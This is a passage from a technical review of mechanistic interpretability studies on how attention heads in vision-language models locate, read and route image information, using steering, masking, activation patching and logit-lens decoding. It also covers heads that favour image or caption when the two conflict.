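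| Question and attending position | Steering: selected heads | Steering: random average | Necessity: selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, last prompt token | 0.159 | 0.092 | −0.002 |
| Position, question tokens | 0.169 | −0.056 | 0.036 |
| Position, answer tokens | 0.073 | 0.025 | 0.038 |
| Description, last prompt token | −0.132 | 0.257 | −0.002 |
| Description, question tokens | 0.148 | 0.147 | 0.126 |
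| Description, answer tokens | 0.102 | 0.084 | 0.010 |

None of the twelve sets of heads steered significantly better than its random sets. Even a score of 0.169 against a random-set average of −0.056 is weak evidence, because 4 of the 20 random sets in that comparison scored at least 0.169. Across all settings, individual random sets scored between −0.34 and +0.84. The set found by applying Gandikota and Bau's own method to comics had a steering contrast of −0.003.

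It isn't clear why some random sets steer so well. The random sets for a given setting occupy the same layers, so depth can't explain the variation among them. How much their heads normally attend to the image didn't predict how well they steer either.

### Heads the model needs

The necessity results were much less variable. On both comics and photographs, every set of heads found from question tokens had a larger effect than each of its 20 random sets, and none of the sets found from the last prompt token did.

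With only 20 random sets, a result can't be significant after correction for twelve settings, because the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, and multiplying it by twelve gives 0.57. Kadir and Sonntag therefore drew 250 random sets for each of the two strongest settings, which combine descriptions with question tokens. The selected heads scored 0.116 on comics and 0.126 on photographs, higher than every random set. These scores were 17.5 and 19.2 standard deviations above the random average, and the corrected p-value was 0.048 for both.

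The number of standard deviations is so large mainly because the standard deviation across the random sets is only 0.007. The effect itself is moderate. Masking lowered the probability of the correct option from 0.995 to about 0.88, so the model could usually still recognise the object when 100 of its most relevant heads couldn't attend to the image.

Several checks make general damage an unlikely explanation:

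- Masking the image attention of 400 random heads gave a contrast of 0.025, a fifth of the effect of the 100 selected heads.
- Masking the 100 heads that attend most to the image gave −0.002.
- Random heads matched on both layer and image attention had no more effect than the other random heads.

These checks measured image attention from the last prompt token, but the selected heads matter at the question tokens, and a head can attend to the image from one position but not the other. A stricter control would match the heads on how much they attend to the image from the question tokens. Without it, some of the effect may come from a general tendency to attend to the image from those tokens, whether or not the head selects the right region.

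*Seen but Unsaid* (2026), which studies how models compare two images, also tests control heads with about as much attention between the images as the selected heads. In three of its four comparisons, these controls did about as well as random heads. In the fourth, they closed about 40% of the gap between random heads and the selected heads. The amount of attention seems to explain little of what makes the selected heads useful in that task.

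The heads' effect also depends on which region they attend to. Kadir and Sonntag used a grid of four photographs and stopped the heads from attending to one cell at a time. They measured how much lower the probability of the correct answer was with the target cell hidden than with another cell hidden. Both conditions hide one cell, so general damage largely cancels out. The largest possible difference, measured by greying out the cell itself, was 0.716. Sets of heads found from question tokens gave differences between 0.19 and 0.38, and sets found from answer tokens between 0.18 and 0.27. No set found from the last prompt token exceeded 0.007.

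The result mostly holds in other models. In five other models, all sets of heads found from question or answer tokens had a larger necessity contrast than a layer-matched random set, though each comparison used only one random set. The set found from the last prompt token had almost no effect in four of the models, but in Qwen3.5-9B it scored 0.223, about the same as the other sets.

### Why the steering results conflict

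Both studies used Qwen3-VL-8B and the same default strength, but one found that gaze heads steer far better than random heads, and the other found no reliable difference.

The judge probably doesn't explain the 83% accuracy. Kadir and Sonntag note that the judge in the released code for gaze heads always has to pick a panel. The instructions printed in *Gaze Heads* instead allow it to mark an answer as incoherent. But even if the judge had to guess, it would be right only about one time in six.

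Gandikota and Bau compared gaze heads with a single random set, but chance is unlikely to explain their result. They repeated the comparison with eight different numbers of heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, and the random heads never exceeded 15.3%. However, none of these random sets matched the gaze heads in the number of heads per layer. Random sets drawn mostly from layers 20 to 28 might steer better.

The difference between the tasks is a more plausible explanation. In the comic test, the model writes a description, and the researchers steer the heads at every token it writes. Gaze heads follow the panel the model is describing, so they should matter most in this test. The multiple-choice test stops before the model writes anything. It also requires the model to match a cell's content to a letter, which may involve other heads.

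Results from other models also suggest that the tasks measure different things. Ovis1.5-8B reached 68.7% on the comics, but when Kadir and Sonntag steered its top 20 gaze heads on 14 multiple-choice tasks, the steering contrast was −0.001. In Qwen3-VL-8B, gaze heads scored 0.139 on the 11 of these tasks with no known shortcuts, and a layer-matched random set scored 0.102, 73% as much.

Steering strength also matters. In a pilot experiment, Kadir and Sonntag lowered $\beta$ from 10,000 to 3 and compared each of four selected sets of heads with five layer-matched random sets.

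| Heads selected by | Selected heads, β = 3 | Random average, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Description, question tokens, comics | 0.869 | −0.103 |
| Description, question tokens, photographs | 0.789 | 0.204 |
| Position, last prompt token, comics | 0.308 | −0.134 |
| Position, last prompt token, photographs | 0.027 | 0.072 |

Each of the first three sets scored higher than all five of its random sets. This is only suggestive, since a set no better than random would beat five others one time in six. But 0.869 is far above the 0.173 the same heads scored at full strength.

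One possible explanation follows from the softmax. The heads selected by descriptions, question tokens and comics put 17% of their attention on the image on average, while their random counterparts put 5%. Suppose each head spreads this attention evenly over the four cells. With $\beta = 3$, steering raises the target cell's share of the head's total attention to 51% for a selected head but only 21% for a random one. With $\beta = 10{,}000$, the share is 100% for both. Strong steering therefore removes the difference in attention to the image between the two kinds of head, and stops the selected heads from attending to the question. This is an inference from the formula, and it doesn't explain why random sets differ so much from each other at full strength.

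Weak steering can't fully explain why the two studies disagree either, because gaze heads did better than random heads on the comics at every strength Gandikota and Bau tried. With $\beta = 10$, gaze heads reached 79.8% and random heads reached 13.8%. The comic results are good evidence that gaze heads can control what Qwen3-VL-8B describes. They are weaker evidence that these heads are special among the heads in their layers, and they don't show that the heads are necessary for answering ordinary questions.

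### Question tokens or answer tokens

The necessity results also seem to conflict with Park and colleagues' finding that attention from answer tokens is the best guide to which heads matter. When they masked 20 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, its accuracy at drawing boxes fell to 20% for heads chosen using attention from answer tokens and to 51% for heads chosen using attention from prompt tokens. In Kadir and Sonntag's test with a single photograph, the heads found from descriptions and question tokens had the largest effect.

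Differences between the tasks may explain much of this. To draw a box, the model writes a series of coordinates, and each new token can attend to the image directly, so heads that do this at the answer tokens would be important. In the multiple-choice test, the researchers read the probabilities before the model writes any answer tokens, so information from the image has to reach the last prompt token, either directly or through the question and the options.

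In the multiple-choice test, image information seems to reach the last prompt token indirectly, through the question and option tokens. Blocking the selected heads' attention to the image at just the question and option tokens gave a necessity contrast of 0.140, slightly more than the 0.126 from blocking it everywhere. Blocking it at just the last prompt token gave 0.000. This fits the two-step route that Zhang and colleagues found in LLaVA.

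The task may determine which attending position works best, but this is still an inference because neither study applied the same masking to both tasks. Park and colleagues deleted the whole output of 20 heads, while Kadir and Sonntag blocked only the image attention of 100 heads. The number of heads masked also matters. With 50 heads masked in Qwen3-VL-8B, choosing them from prompt tokens lowered box-drawing accuracy slightly more than choosing them from answer tokens (to 7% rather than 9%).

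The two methods also find many of the same heads. When the questions are descriptions, the sets found from question tokens and answer tokens share 79 of 100 heads on comics and 70 on photographs. Heads chosen from answer tokens were necessary in the test that hid one cell of a grid, even though the model wrote no answer in that test. Many of these heads probably attend to the relevant region from both positions, and the task determines at which position the model depends on them.

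## What information the heads pass on

A head that attends to a dog in a photograph may pass on that the object is a dog, or only where it is. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues found in *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) that different groups of heads do these two jobs in Qwen3-VL-8B. One group passes on the position of the panel that a question asks about, and another passes on the letter printed in that panel. Most other experiments show that a head's output affects the answer, but not whether the output carries an object's identity or its position.

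### Telling content from an address

A head's output can carry **content** (what an image region shows), an **address** (which region holds the answer) or an **instruction** (what the prompt asks for, such as an answer in French). Activation patching can distinguish the three if each would lead to a different answer.

Suppose the target image shows a dog on the left and a cat with a collar on the right. The source image shows a fox with a collar on the left and a horse on the right. We ask the model "Which animal is wearing a collar?" about each image, and it answers "cat" for the target and "fox" for the source. We then copy one head's output from the source run into the target run.

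| Answer after the patch | What the head's output carried |
|---|---|
| Fox | Content |
| Dog | An address (the left side) |
| Cat | Nothing that changes the answer |

The dog is the wrong answer for the target and doesn't appear in the source, so the model can only arrive at it by combining the source's location with the target's image. To test whether the heads pass on an instruction, we would keep the image the same and change the question.

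If the answer becomes "fox", the head may not have read the fox from the image, because late in the model a head can copy an answer that other heads have already written at a text position. A stricter test is to keep the head's attention weights and replace only the values at the image tokens with those from the source. The head still attends to the right side of the picture, where the source has a horse. If the answer becomes "horse", the head takes content directly from the image. Huangfu and colleagues ran this kind of test by replacing the values at a single printed character.

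### Patching between matched photographs

Golovanevsky and colleagues also patch individual heads between their matched images. Some pairs show different animals, such as the puppy and the goat, while others show objects in different states or faces with different expressions. Each question offers a right and a wrong answer, as in "Is this person feeling happy or angry?" They measure how far each patch moves the logit difference between the two answers towards the clean image's answer. In a second set of runs, they keep the image and replace both options in the question.

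The paper calls a head universal if its effect is two standard deviations above the average on every task. BLIP has three such heads. Head 0 of layer 3 matters when either the image or the text changes, head 3 of layer 5 only when the image changes, and head 11 of layer 0 only when the text changes. LLaVA-1.5-7B has six or seven heads that matter in either case (the paper gives both numbers).

The size of the effect depends on which position is patched. In LLaVA, patching a head at the correct option in the question moved the logit difference by at most 0.016 on average. Patching at the label that starts the model's reply moved it by up to 0.4, enough to shift a 50-50 choice to about 60-40. In BLIP, the researchers patched the correct option and report effects of up to 20% when the image changes and 6% when the text changes.

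Golovanevsky and colleagues then assign roles to these heads:

- **Object detection:** BLIP's head 0 of layer 3 attends from a word to the matching part of the image, such as from "anger" to the mouth.
- **Object suppression:** Head 3 of layer 5 attends away from the object and towards patches that act as attention sinks.
- **Outlier suppression:** Head 11 of layer 0, and all the heads in LLaVA that matter for both modalities, attend less to those patches and spread their attention evenly over the rest.

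They conclude that BLIP's cross-attention heads link words to parts of the image, while LLaVA's self-attention heads don't.

The patching is good evidence that these heads' outputs depend on what the image shows, but their roles are inferred from attention maps. The conclusion about LLaVA is too strong because a head that spreads its attention evenly can still pass on information about an object, whose values are part of the average. Kim and colleagues traced information in the same LLaVA model from the object's tokens to the label that starts the reply, where Golovanevsky and colleagues found even attention.

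The image pairs also don't show whether a head passes on what is in the image or where to find it, because the puppy and the goat come from different photographs and may be in different places. Since the question names both options, a head could also signal that one option matches the image without passing on a representation of either animal. The sample is selective too, since the researchers kept only questions that BLIP answered correctly. On the dataset with the puppy and the goat, that was 16% of questions under exact-match scoring.

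### Turning a head's output into words

Another approach is to decode a head's output with the logit lens. The last step of a language model multiplies the residual stream by an unembedding matrix, which has one row per token in the vocabulary, to score every token. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an intermediate vector, such as a head's output. If that output points in the direction for "red", "red" gets a high score.

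Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, extend the logit lens to many examples at once. Let $H$ hold a head's outputs, one row per example, and let $D$ be the unembedding matrix. They approximate $H$ with a small number of rows of $D$:

$$H \approx W D, \qquad p = \arg\max_j \lVert D_j R^{\top} \rVert_1$$

Here $W$ holds the coefficients and $R$ is the part of $H$ that the tokens chosen so far don't explain. Each step adds the token $p$ whose direction best matches $R$ across all examples, then refits the coefficients. A single step on one example is the logit lens. Once "red" is chosen, tokens that explain the same part of $H$ match $R$ less well, so the list is less redundant.

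To find heads for a concept, the researchers restrict $D$ to a list of words, such as colours, and rank heads by how much of the variation in their outputs those words explain. They then multiply the outputs of the top heads by −1 to suppress the concept or by 5 to amplify it. Multiplying by −1 is a stronger intervention than deleting the output, because a head that added 1.3 to the score of "dog" now subtracts 1.3.

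In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, inverting the top 16 heads for colours (about 1.6% of the model's heads) removed nearly all colour words from captions of photographs. "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" became "A small dachshund wearing a sweater." The captions kept more than 80% of their original score for similarity to human captions. Amplifying 32 heads raised the number of words for colours, sentiments or quantities by more than 60%.

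Basile and colleagues also tested image classification. Inverting 32 heads chosen using the class names severely reduced accuracy on six datasets, while inverting 32 layer-matched random heads did much less damage. Heads chosen for handwritten digits also mattered for classifying traffic signs, many of which contain numbers.

These edits show that a few heads control which kinds of word the model writes. They are weaker evidence that the heads carry the information that the sweater is pink. The researchers counted colour words, so a caption with the wrong colour counted as much as one with the right colour. A head that only made colour adjectives more likely could therefore produce the same result. One could check this by patching the same heads from a photograph of a green sweater and seeing whether "pink" becomes "green".

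The researchers also decoded the heads' outputs only at the image tokens, averaged over the whole image, but changed the outputs at every position, including the words of the caption. The colour words may have disappeared because of the change at the text positions, where the same heads could be doing something else.

A more general weakness of decoding is that it can only find information that has a word. A position such as "the third panel from the left" has no token of its own, so a head that passes it on may decode to a list of irrelevant words even if the model can't answer without that head. A list of sensible words also doesn't guarantee that a head is specific to them. When Basile and colleagues inverted the heads that the logit lens ranked highest for country names in the text-only model Mistral-7B, performance fell just as much on questions with other answers.

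### Counting dots

In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) combine patching, attention and decoding to study how Qwen2.5-VL-7B counts. They made 100 pairs of images with different numbers of black dots, such as three and five, but otherwise the same layout. They copied the internal state of some tokens from the model's run on one image into its run on the other, and recorded how often the answer changed to the first image's number.

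Patching the image tokens was most effective before layer 15, and its effect dropped sharply from there. Patching the last prompt token then became more effective, peaking at layer 23. Patching the question had a negligible effect at every layer. The number therefore seems to move straight from the image to the last token in layers 15 to 22. Kim and colleagues found a similar direct route, and each experiment used one question for all its images.

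Che and colleagues patched heads one at a time and found that 43 of 784 (5.5%) changed the logit difference by more than 0.05. They sorted heads into four groups based on this effect, attention to the image, and decoded output.

| Group | Where | Attention to the image | Decoded output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual grounding heads | Mostly layer 1 | High, on the objects | Colours and shapes |
| Cross-modal routing heads | Layers 18 to 24 | High | Numbers |
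| Counting aggregation heads | Late layers | Low | Numbers |
| Awareness heads | Layers 23 and 26 | Not part of the definition | Whether an object exists, how hard the count is |

There is fairly good evidence that the routing heads pass content from image to text. They attend to the dots, and patching these heads moves the answer towards the other number, which is a count rather than a location. The aggregation heads attend mostly to text, so they probably pass on a number that earlier heads have retrieved.

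However, the line between heads that move visual features and heads that encode the count is blurred. Head 23 in layer 19 is a routing head, but its top decoded token is already the Chinese word for "three". The addition may happen before this head acts, possibly in the image tokens. Che and colleagues note that a linear classifier can count such dots with over 99% accuracy before the language backbone has processed them. The two groups are also defined partly by decoding to numbers, which may make both look tidier than they otherwise would.

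The decoder itself can add information. Che and colleagues take a head's output $z$, pass it through a learned translator and then apply the unembedding matrix $U$:

$$\text{logits} = U(Az + b) + c$$

If the head writes nothing, $z$ is zero but the logits are $Ub + c$, so the method still returns a list of words. The translator also learns to predict the model's final output from the whole residual stream, so when it receives only one head's small contribution, it may produce a plausible answer that the head didn't carry. Decoding a zero vector and random heads from the same layer would show how much of each list comes from the translator.

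This matters most for the awareness heads. The output of head 19 in layer 23 decodes to words such as "no" and "unnecessary" for a single dot, and to words including the Chinese for "difficult" and "impossible" for many dots. Che and colleagues infer that the head estimates difficulty. The words suggest this, but confirming it would require an experiment showing that changing the head's output makes the model more or less hesitant to give a number.

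Che and colleagues also used their groups of heads to guide fine-tuning on 8,000 simple images. Accuracy at counting objects in photorealistic images rose from 73.5% to 84.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same images raised it to 79.8%, so only the remaining five points could be evidence for the roles they assign to the heads.

### Identifying an object and outlining it

For a box around an object, the answer is itself a location, so content and address are harder to separate. Schaumlöffel and colleagues paired 50 photographs with copies in which an image generator had removed one object and filled in the background. They patched each head from the original photograph into the copy and measured perplexity, which is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. A head's mediation fraction is the share of the lost performance that patching it restores:

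$$\text{MF} = \frac{P_{\text{removed}} - P_{\text{patched}}}{P_{\text{removed}} - P_{\text{original}}}$$

If the correct box has a perplexity of 2 with the original photograph, 5 without the object and 3.5 after the patch, the head's mediation fraction is 0.5.

Most heads with a nonzero fraction are in layers 11 to 16 in LLaVA-1.5 and layers 16 to 22 in InternVL3.5-8B. The top ten heads for drawing a box and the top ten for confirming that the object is present have only one or two heads in common, but in LLaVA-1.5-7B the top 50 for each task have 20 in common, compared with two or three expected by chance.

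The researchers also support their argument that identification comes before localization by blocking attention to the object four layers at a time. Both tasks depended on the same early layers, and localization also depended on some later processing.

This order is plausible, but removing heads showed only that the model's boxes get worse without the identification heads. If identification comes first, the model should still be able to confirm that the object is there after the heads specific to localization are removed. The control heads are also a weak comparison, because they had mediation fractions near zero and many of them would lie outside the layers that matter. Since the prompt for a box names the object, "identification" here may mean finding the image tokens that match that name.

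In a further experiment, the researchers copied some of an object's image tokens into the positions around it, so that parts of a face might appear below the mouth. The predicted box grew to include those positions. The researchers call this containerization, meaning that the box covers the positions that hold object tokens, however those tokens are arranged.

The arrangement of tokens inside an object matters a good deal for localization in at least one model. Shuffling those tokens lowered InternVL3.5-8B's localization score from 73% to 38%, while LLaVA-1.5-7B's stayed at 35%.

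None of this shows what the important heads pass on. Removing a dog removes both its identity and its location, so a head that passes on either one would score well. In the identification task, where the answer is yes or no, a head could also restore the answer by passing on only that the object is present. Moving the dog to another part of the photograph would be more informative, because if a patched head carried the dog's location, the box should move to the dog's position in the source image.

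### Finding a panel and reading it

Gandikota and colleagues designed their task so that these possibilities lead to different answers. Each image is a strip of four panels, each containing a shape with a letter inside it. The question is, for example, "What is the letter inside the star?" The source and target runs differ in both the image and the question.

| Run | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 | Question | Answer |
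|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Star, A | Heart, B | Circle, C | Square, D | Star | A |
| Source | Circle, E | Square, F | Heart, G | Star, H | Heart | G |

If a patch from the source changes the target's answer to G, the patch carried the source's letter. If the answer becomes C, the patch carried the address of panel 3. If the answer becomes B, the patch carried only the request for a heart, which the model then found in the target's image. If the answer becomes D, the patch carried the source's layout, in which the star is in panel 4.

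The researchers searched all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-VL-8B, used separate examples to choose how many heads to include, and tested the chosen sets on 500 new pairs. As controls, they used random heads from the same layers.

**Binding heads** work at the word "star" in the question, in layers 15 to 21. Patching the outputs of 16 of them changed the answer to C in 85.9% of cases, compared with at most 0.1% for random heads. Binding heads therefore pass on the panel's address, since passing on the letter would have changed the answer to G.

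The researchers also patched parts of the attention computation separately. Replacing the queries of eight heads produced B in 81.0% of cases, and giving eight heads the source's image keys produced D in 83.1%. Doing both produced C in 95.0%. The queries carry the request from the text, and the keys carry the layout from the image.

This is strong evidence that the address combines information from the text and the image. Each of the four combinations of request and layout selects a different panel, so neither the text nor the image alone determines the address. Patching the heads' outputs also shows that the model's answer depends on the address.

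When the binding heads read the source's image values instead, the answer stayed at A in 95.4% of cases. This result alone is weak evidence that the heads carry no content, because later layers might not use the content they receive. Together with the change to C, it shows that the model uses the heads' output as an address.

**Relay heads** carry the address to the colon at the end of the prompt, where the model answers. Replacing the values that 16 of them read from earlier tokens produced C in 87.5% of cases. Stopping them from attending to the text left only 7.8% of answers unchanged, compared with 99.8% for random heads.

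**Gaze heads** then use the address to read the panel. Replacing the queries of 32 heads at the colon made them read panel 3 and changed the answer to C in 74.0% of cases. When the heads kept their own queries and keys but read the source's image values, the answer became E, the source's letter in panel 1, in 93.7% of cases. This is the clearest evidence so far that grounded content passes through a set of heads, because the intervention changed only the values the heads took from the image.

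The gaze heads are close to sufficient for a correct answer, but not necessary. When the researchers let only the 32 gaze heads attend to the image, and only at the word "star", the model answered correctly in 95.1% of cases, compared with 4.8% when they used random heads instead. Blocking only the gaze heads' attention to the image left 88.2% of answers correct, because the tokens between "star" and the colon also get information about the letter from the image. Blocking both routes reduced the share of correct answers to 2.6%.

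### Instructions and languages

Letters look the same in every language, so the researchers switched to coloured shapes and asked for a shape's name in English, German, French or Chinese. They took the gaze heads' outputs from a source run and patched them into a target run with a different image and language. The model named the source's shape in 82.0% of cases, always in the target's language. The gaze heads therefore pass on the concept of a circle rather than a word from a particular language, such as "circle" or "cercle".

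A different set of 16 **language heads** supplies the language of the answer. Patching their outputs changed the language in 95.3% of cases and never changed the shape. These heads carry an instruction, even though the question never names a language and the model has to infer it.

Another reason for caution about decoding is that the gaze heads' outputs decode to English or Chinese words whatever the language of the question. If the question is in French, a decoded "circle" would correctly identify the content but not the word the model writes in its answer.

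Another 16 heads, in layers 18 to 23, attend to the instruction "List them from right to left" when the prompt includes it. Blocking this attention returned the list to its usual left-to-right order in 98.4% of cases.

### Keeping track of a list

When several panels contain the requested shape, the model has to keep track of which letters it has already written. Gandikota and colleagues considered whether it might do this by storing a count of its answers, a record of the panels it has used, or the position it has reached.

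They tested this by copying the state of a comma from one list into the start of another. In the source list, the model had already written the letters from panels 2 and 4. In the target, panels 1, 2, 3 and 6 had hearts, and the model hadn't written anything yet. If the comma's state held a count of two, the model would skip two hearts and continue with panel 3. If it held a record of panels 2 and 4, the model would start with panel 1. If it held a position, "done up to panel 4", the model would go to panel 6.

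At layer 20, the model chose panel 6 in 98.4% of cases. Patches at layers 13 to 18 mostly made it choose panel 3, so the comma token encodes a count in earlier layers and a position in later ones.

The position comes largely from the binding heads, which here act at the last letter the model wrote. When the researchers gave these heads the keys from an image in which that letter was one panel further right, the model skipped a panel in 84.2% of cases, compared with none for random heads. So these heads use the letter the model just wrote to find a position, much as they use the word "star".

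The model selects the next panel across layers 20 to 25, not in any small set of heads. The gaze heads act on the result.

### Limits of the reading heads

The gaze heads carry narrower information than their name suggests. When each panel contained a three-letter word and the model had to write it, replacing the heads' image values produced the source's whole word in 1.4% of cases and its first letter in another 15.8%. When only the word "star" in the question and the gaze heads had access to the image, the model usually wrote just the first letter. The researchers had selected these heads using single letters, and searches using shapes and drawn objects found partly different heads.

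Gandikota and Bau earlier ranked heads by their attention to comic panels, and 23 of the 32 gaze heads are in the top 100 of that ranking. About three would be expected by chance. The table compares the two sets on the letter task.

| Heads in Qwen3-VL-8B | Queries patched: reads the source's panel | Image values patched: gives the source's letter |
|---|---|---|
| 32 gaze heads found by patching | 74.0% | 93.7% |
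| Top 100 heads found by attention | 64.2% | 50.0% |

The larger set is almost as good at changing where the model reads, but much worse at supplying the letter. The comparison favours the smaller set because the researchers chose it using this task. Still, it suggests that choosing heads by attention can miss some that retrieve the content. In the earlier steering experiment, redirecting the 100 heads made the model describe a chosen panel. This shows that those heads can control where the model reads, but some of the description's content may have come through other heads.

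Gandikota and colleagues found binding, relay and gaze heads in Qwen3-VL models from 2B to 32B. In 83.6% of the lists the model made of objects in photographs, the gaze heads attended more to the object it was about to name than to the one it had just named. This result doesn't show what information the heads pass on.

The roles also overlap. In the published lists for Qwen3-VL-8B, four of the 32 gaze heads are also binding heads, and four others are relay heads. The researchers tested each set as a whole, so it isn't certain what these eight heads do individually. But the same head may well pass on an address at the word "star" and a letter at the colon. If so, its role depends on the token it attends from.

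## How heads act when image and text disagree

If a photograph of a dog has the caption "A photo of a dog", a model that answers "dog" may have used either the image or the caption. If the caption says "cat" instead, the answer shows which source had more influence. Researchers can therefore use conflicting inputs to test whether a head favours the image, the text or whichever source the question asks about. These inputs don't by themselves show whether the model combined the two sources or picked one.

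### Photographs with the wrong caption

*How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2025) pairs images from five datasets with captions that give a randomly chosen wrong label. The label names the main object in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet100 and Pascal VOC, and a bird's main colour in CUB-Color. Each prompt contains the image, the false caption and a question about one of them, such as "What is in the image?" or "What does the caption say?" The model picks from five options, always including the true label and the false one.

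The tests covered LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, all with about 7 billion parameters. When the image and caption disagreed, nearly all of the models did worse on nearly every dataset than when they received only one of the two, and most of the wrong answers were the label from the source they weren't asked about. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision had the most trouble reporting the caption, although they only had to copy a word from it. Qwen2.5-VL answered 91.7% of image questions correctly on Pascal VOC but only 34.5% on CIFAR-10 and 31.4% on CIFAR-100, where it tended to follow the caption.

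The models may make these errors because they lose one of the two labels during processing. To check, the researchers trained linear classifiers to recover each label from the models' internal vectors. On Pascal VOC, the classifiers recovered both labels with very high accuracy after the early layers, whichever source the question asked about. Another classifier detected whether the image and caption agreed, with accuracy close to 100% in the final layers. The internal vectors therefore usually contain both labels, and information about the conflict, when the models answer incorrectly. However, these results don't show that the models use this information.

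### Which label organises the vectors

Hua and colleagues then asked which of the two labels dominates the vectors. They sorted the vectors for all mismatched pairs into as many clusters as there are classes, using k-means, which groups vectors that lie close together. They compared the clusters with the image labels and with the caption labels using a score called the V-Measure:

$$V = \frac{2hc}{h + c}$$

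Here $h$ is 1 if each cluster contains only one label, and $c$ is 1 if all examples of a label are in the same cluster. Suppose the classes are dog, cat and horse, which gives six mismatched pairs. If the clusters match the image labels, both dog photographs are in one cluster, whether captioned "cat" or "horse". The V-Measure is then 1 for the image labels and about 0.37 for the caption labels. The caption score is above 0 because no dog photograph is captioned "dog", so the photograph rules out one of the three captions.

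The researchers subtracted the V-Measure of the misleading source from that of the source the model was asked about. When Qwen2.5-VL was asked about the image, the difference was 0.567 on Pascal VOC and −0.277 on CIFAR-100. Across all models, datasets and question types, the correlation between this difference and accuracy was 0.94.

This correlation uses vectors from the last layer, where a model about to answer "cat" should have a vector similar to those for other "cat" answers. The clusters may therefore reflect the model's decision rather than explain it. The results from changing individual heads are better evidence of what causes the decision.

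### Router heads and promotion heads

Hua and colleagues multiplied one head's output at the last prompt token by a factor $\alpha$ between −10 and 10 and changed nothing else. A factor of 1 leaves the model unchanged, 0 deletes the head's output, and −1 reverses it. They tried 21 values for each head of Qwen2.5-VL on 100 mismatched image-caption pairs from Pascal VOC, asking about both the image and the caption.

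Two kinds of head have been described. As $\alpha$ increases, a **router head** makes the model more likely to report whichever source the question asks about. A **promotion head** favours the same source regardless of the question. The clearest examples were head 14 of layer 11 (router), head 26 of layer 19 (image promotion) and head 26 of layer 13 (caption promotion).

The researchers then set $\alpha$ to 10 and tested these three heads on all five datasets. The table gives the original accuracy in percent and the change in percentage points.

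| Question and head amplified | Pascal VOC | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet100 | CUB-Color |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Image question, original** | 91.7 | 34.5 | 31.4 | 88.3 | 59.4 |
| Router head | +3.5 | +9.9 | +9.1 | +3.0 | +1.4 |
| Image head | +4.6 | +12.9 | +10.1 | +4.5 | +3.7 |
| Caption head | −18.3 | −9.7 | −7.0 | −18.0 | −19.1 |
| **Caption question, original** | 86.0 | 98.3 | 98.4 | 86.6 | 78.1 |
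| Router head | +6.3 | −0.2 | −0.8 | +1.6 | −4.9 |
| Image head | −31.0 | −7.7 | −9.4 | −18.6 | −34.6 |
| Caption head | +10.3 | +1.0 | +0.4 | +8.6 | +17.5 |

The promotion heads transfer well to the four datasets that were not used to choose them. All 16 changes on those datasets have the expected sign, which would be very unlikely if the heads had been picked by chance.

The evidence for the router head is weaker. It improved accuracy on image questions for every dataset, but outside Pascal VOC it improved accuracy on caption questions only for ImageNet100. The two small losses on CIFAR may not matter, since accuracy there was already above 98%. The 4.9-point loss on CUB-Color is harder to dismiss. Hua and colleagues suggest that this loss may be related to Qwen2.5-VL's poor recognition of bird colours, but that doesn't readily explain why the model got worse at reading a colour from a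 caption.

The router head improved answers to image questions less than the image head did on all five datasets, and it improved answers to caption questions less than the caption head did. Unlike those heads, it can improve one kind of answer without making the other much worse. Image accuracy on the CIFAR datasets still stayed below 45%, so the router head alone doesn't fix the model's preference for captions.

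Many heads didn't fit neatly into either group. The trends were often noisy, and the researchers report only the heads with the clearest patterns or the largest improvements. They didn't test how the heads interact. The router head comes before both promotion heads, so it could affect the answer through them or by another path.

### Choosing an answer or combining the evidence

A router head could select between two answers that are each available from a single source. For example, the photograph alone gives "dog", the caption alone gives "cat", and the question determines which one the model reports. The model's answer still depends jointly on the question and the image, because replacing the dog with a horse changes the answer only if the question is about the image. A four-way comparison of questions and images would therefore detect an interaction, even though the model hasn't combined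 the photograph with the caption to work out something that neither contains. The binding heads in Qwen3-VL-8B do more than select an answer, since the panel's address they pass on isn't available from the question or the image alone.

Several of Hua and colleagues' results are consistent with the model selecting between the image's label and the text's. The model keeps both labels, its wrong answers are usually the other source's label, and scaling a head switches its answer from one label to the other. The last result is partly due to the method, because the researchers kept only heads for which a fall in one answer matched a rise in the other.

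They also found that adding a correct caption often made answers about the image more accurate. The model may be combining the two sources, but it could also be selecting one of them. A model that sometimes reports the caption by mistake would still be right whenever the caption agrees with the image.

A better test is to make each source more or less reliable. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) blurs the image and adds noise to the text independently, and finds that the model's preference shifts as the reliability of each source changes. A Bayesian observer with two independent sources would add their evidence:

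$$\log\frac{P(\text{dog})}{P(\text{cat})} = e_{\text{image}} + e_{\text{text}} + b$$

where $e_{\text{image}}$ and $e_{\text{text}}$ are the evidence for "dog" over "cat" from each source and $b$ is a constant bias. If a sharp photograph contributes 3 and the caption −2, "dog" wins. If blurring reduces the photograph's contribution to 1, "cat" wins, although the model's bias hasn't changed. This might also explain Qwen2.5-VL's preference for captions on the CIFAR datasets, whose images are only 32 pixels wide.

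Adding evidence from the image and text is a weak form of combination because the two contributions stay separate. A gradual shift in how often the model answers "dog" could also occur if the model selects one source on each trial and selects the blurred image less often. Researchers could distinguish adding from selecting by measuring the model's confidence on individual trials, or by using questions whose correct answer appears in neither source.

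Some studies locate heads that affect whether the model follows the image or the text. *Instruction Anchor* (2026) ranks heads by their contribution to following the requested source. The top 40 for following the image and the top 40 for following the text share only five heads, but all five are in the top 10. This is compatible with the model having a few general routing heads and many that specialise in one source.

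*Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) looks for "arbitration heads" by copying head outputs from image-only or text-only prompts into prompts where the image and text conflict. It then steers the selected heads by changing how much they attend to each source. The copying step can't easily separate a head that determines which source the model uses from one that carries the source's content. For example, if a head only passes on "dog" from the image, copying its output from the image-only run would favour the image's answer even though the head doesn't arbitrate between sources.

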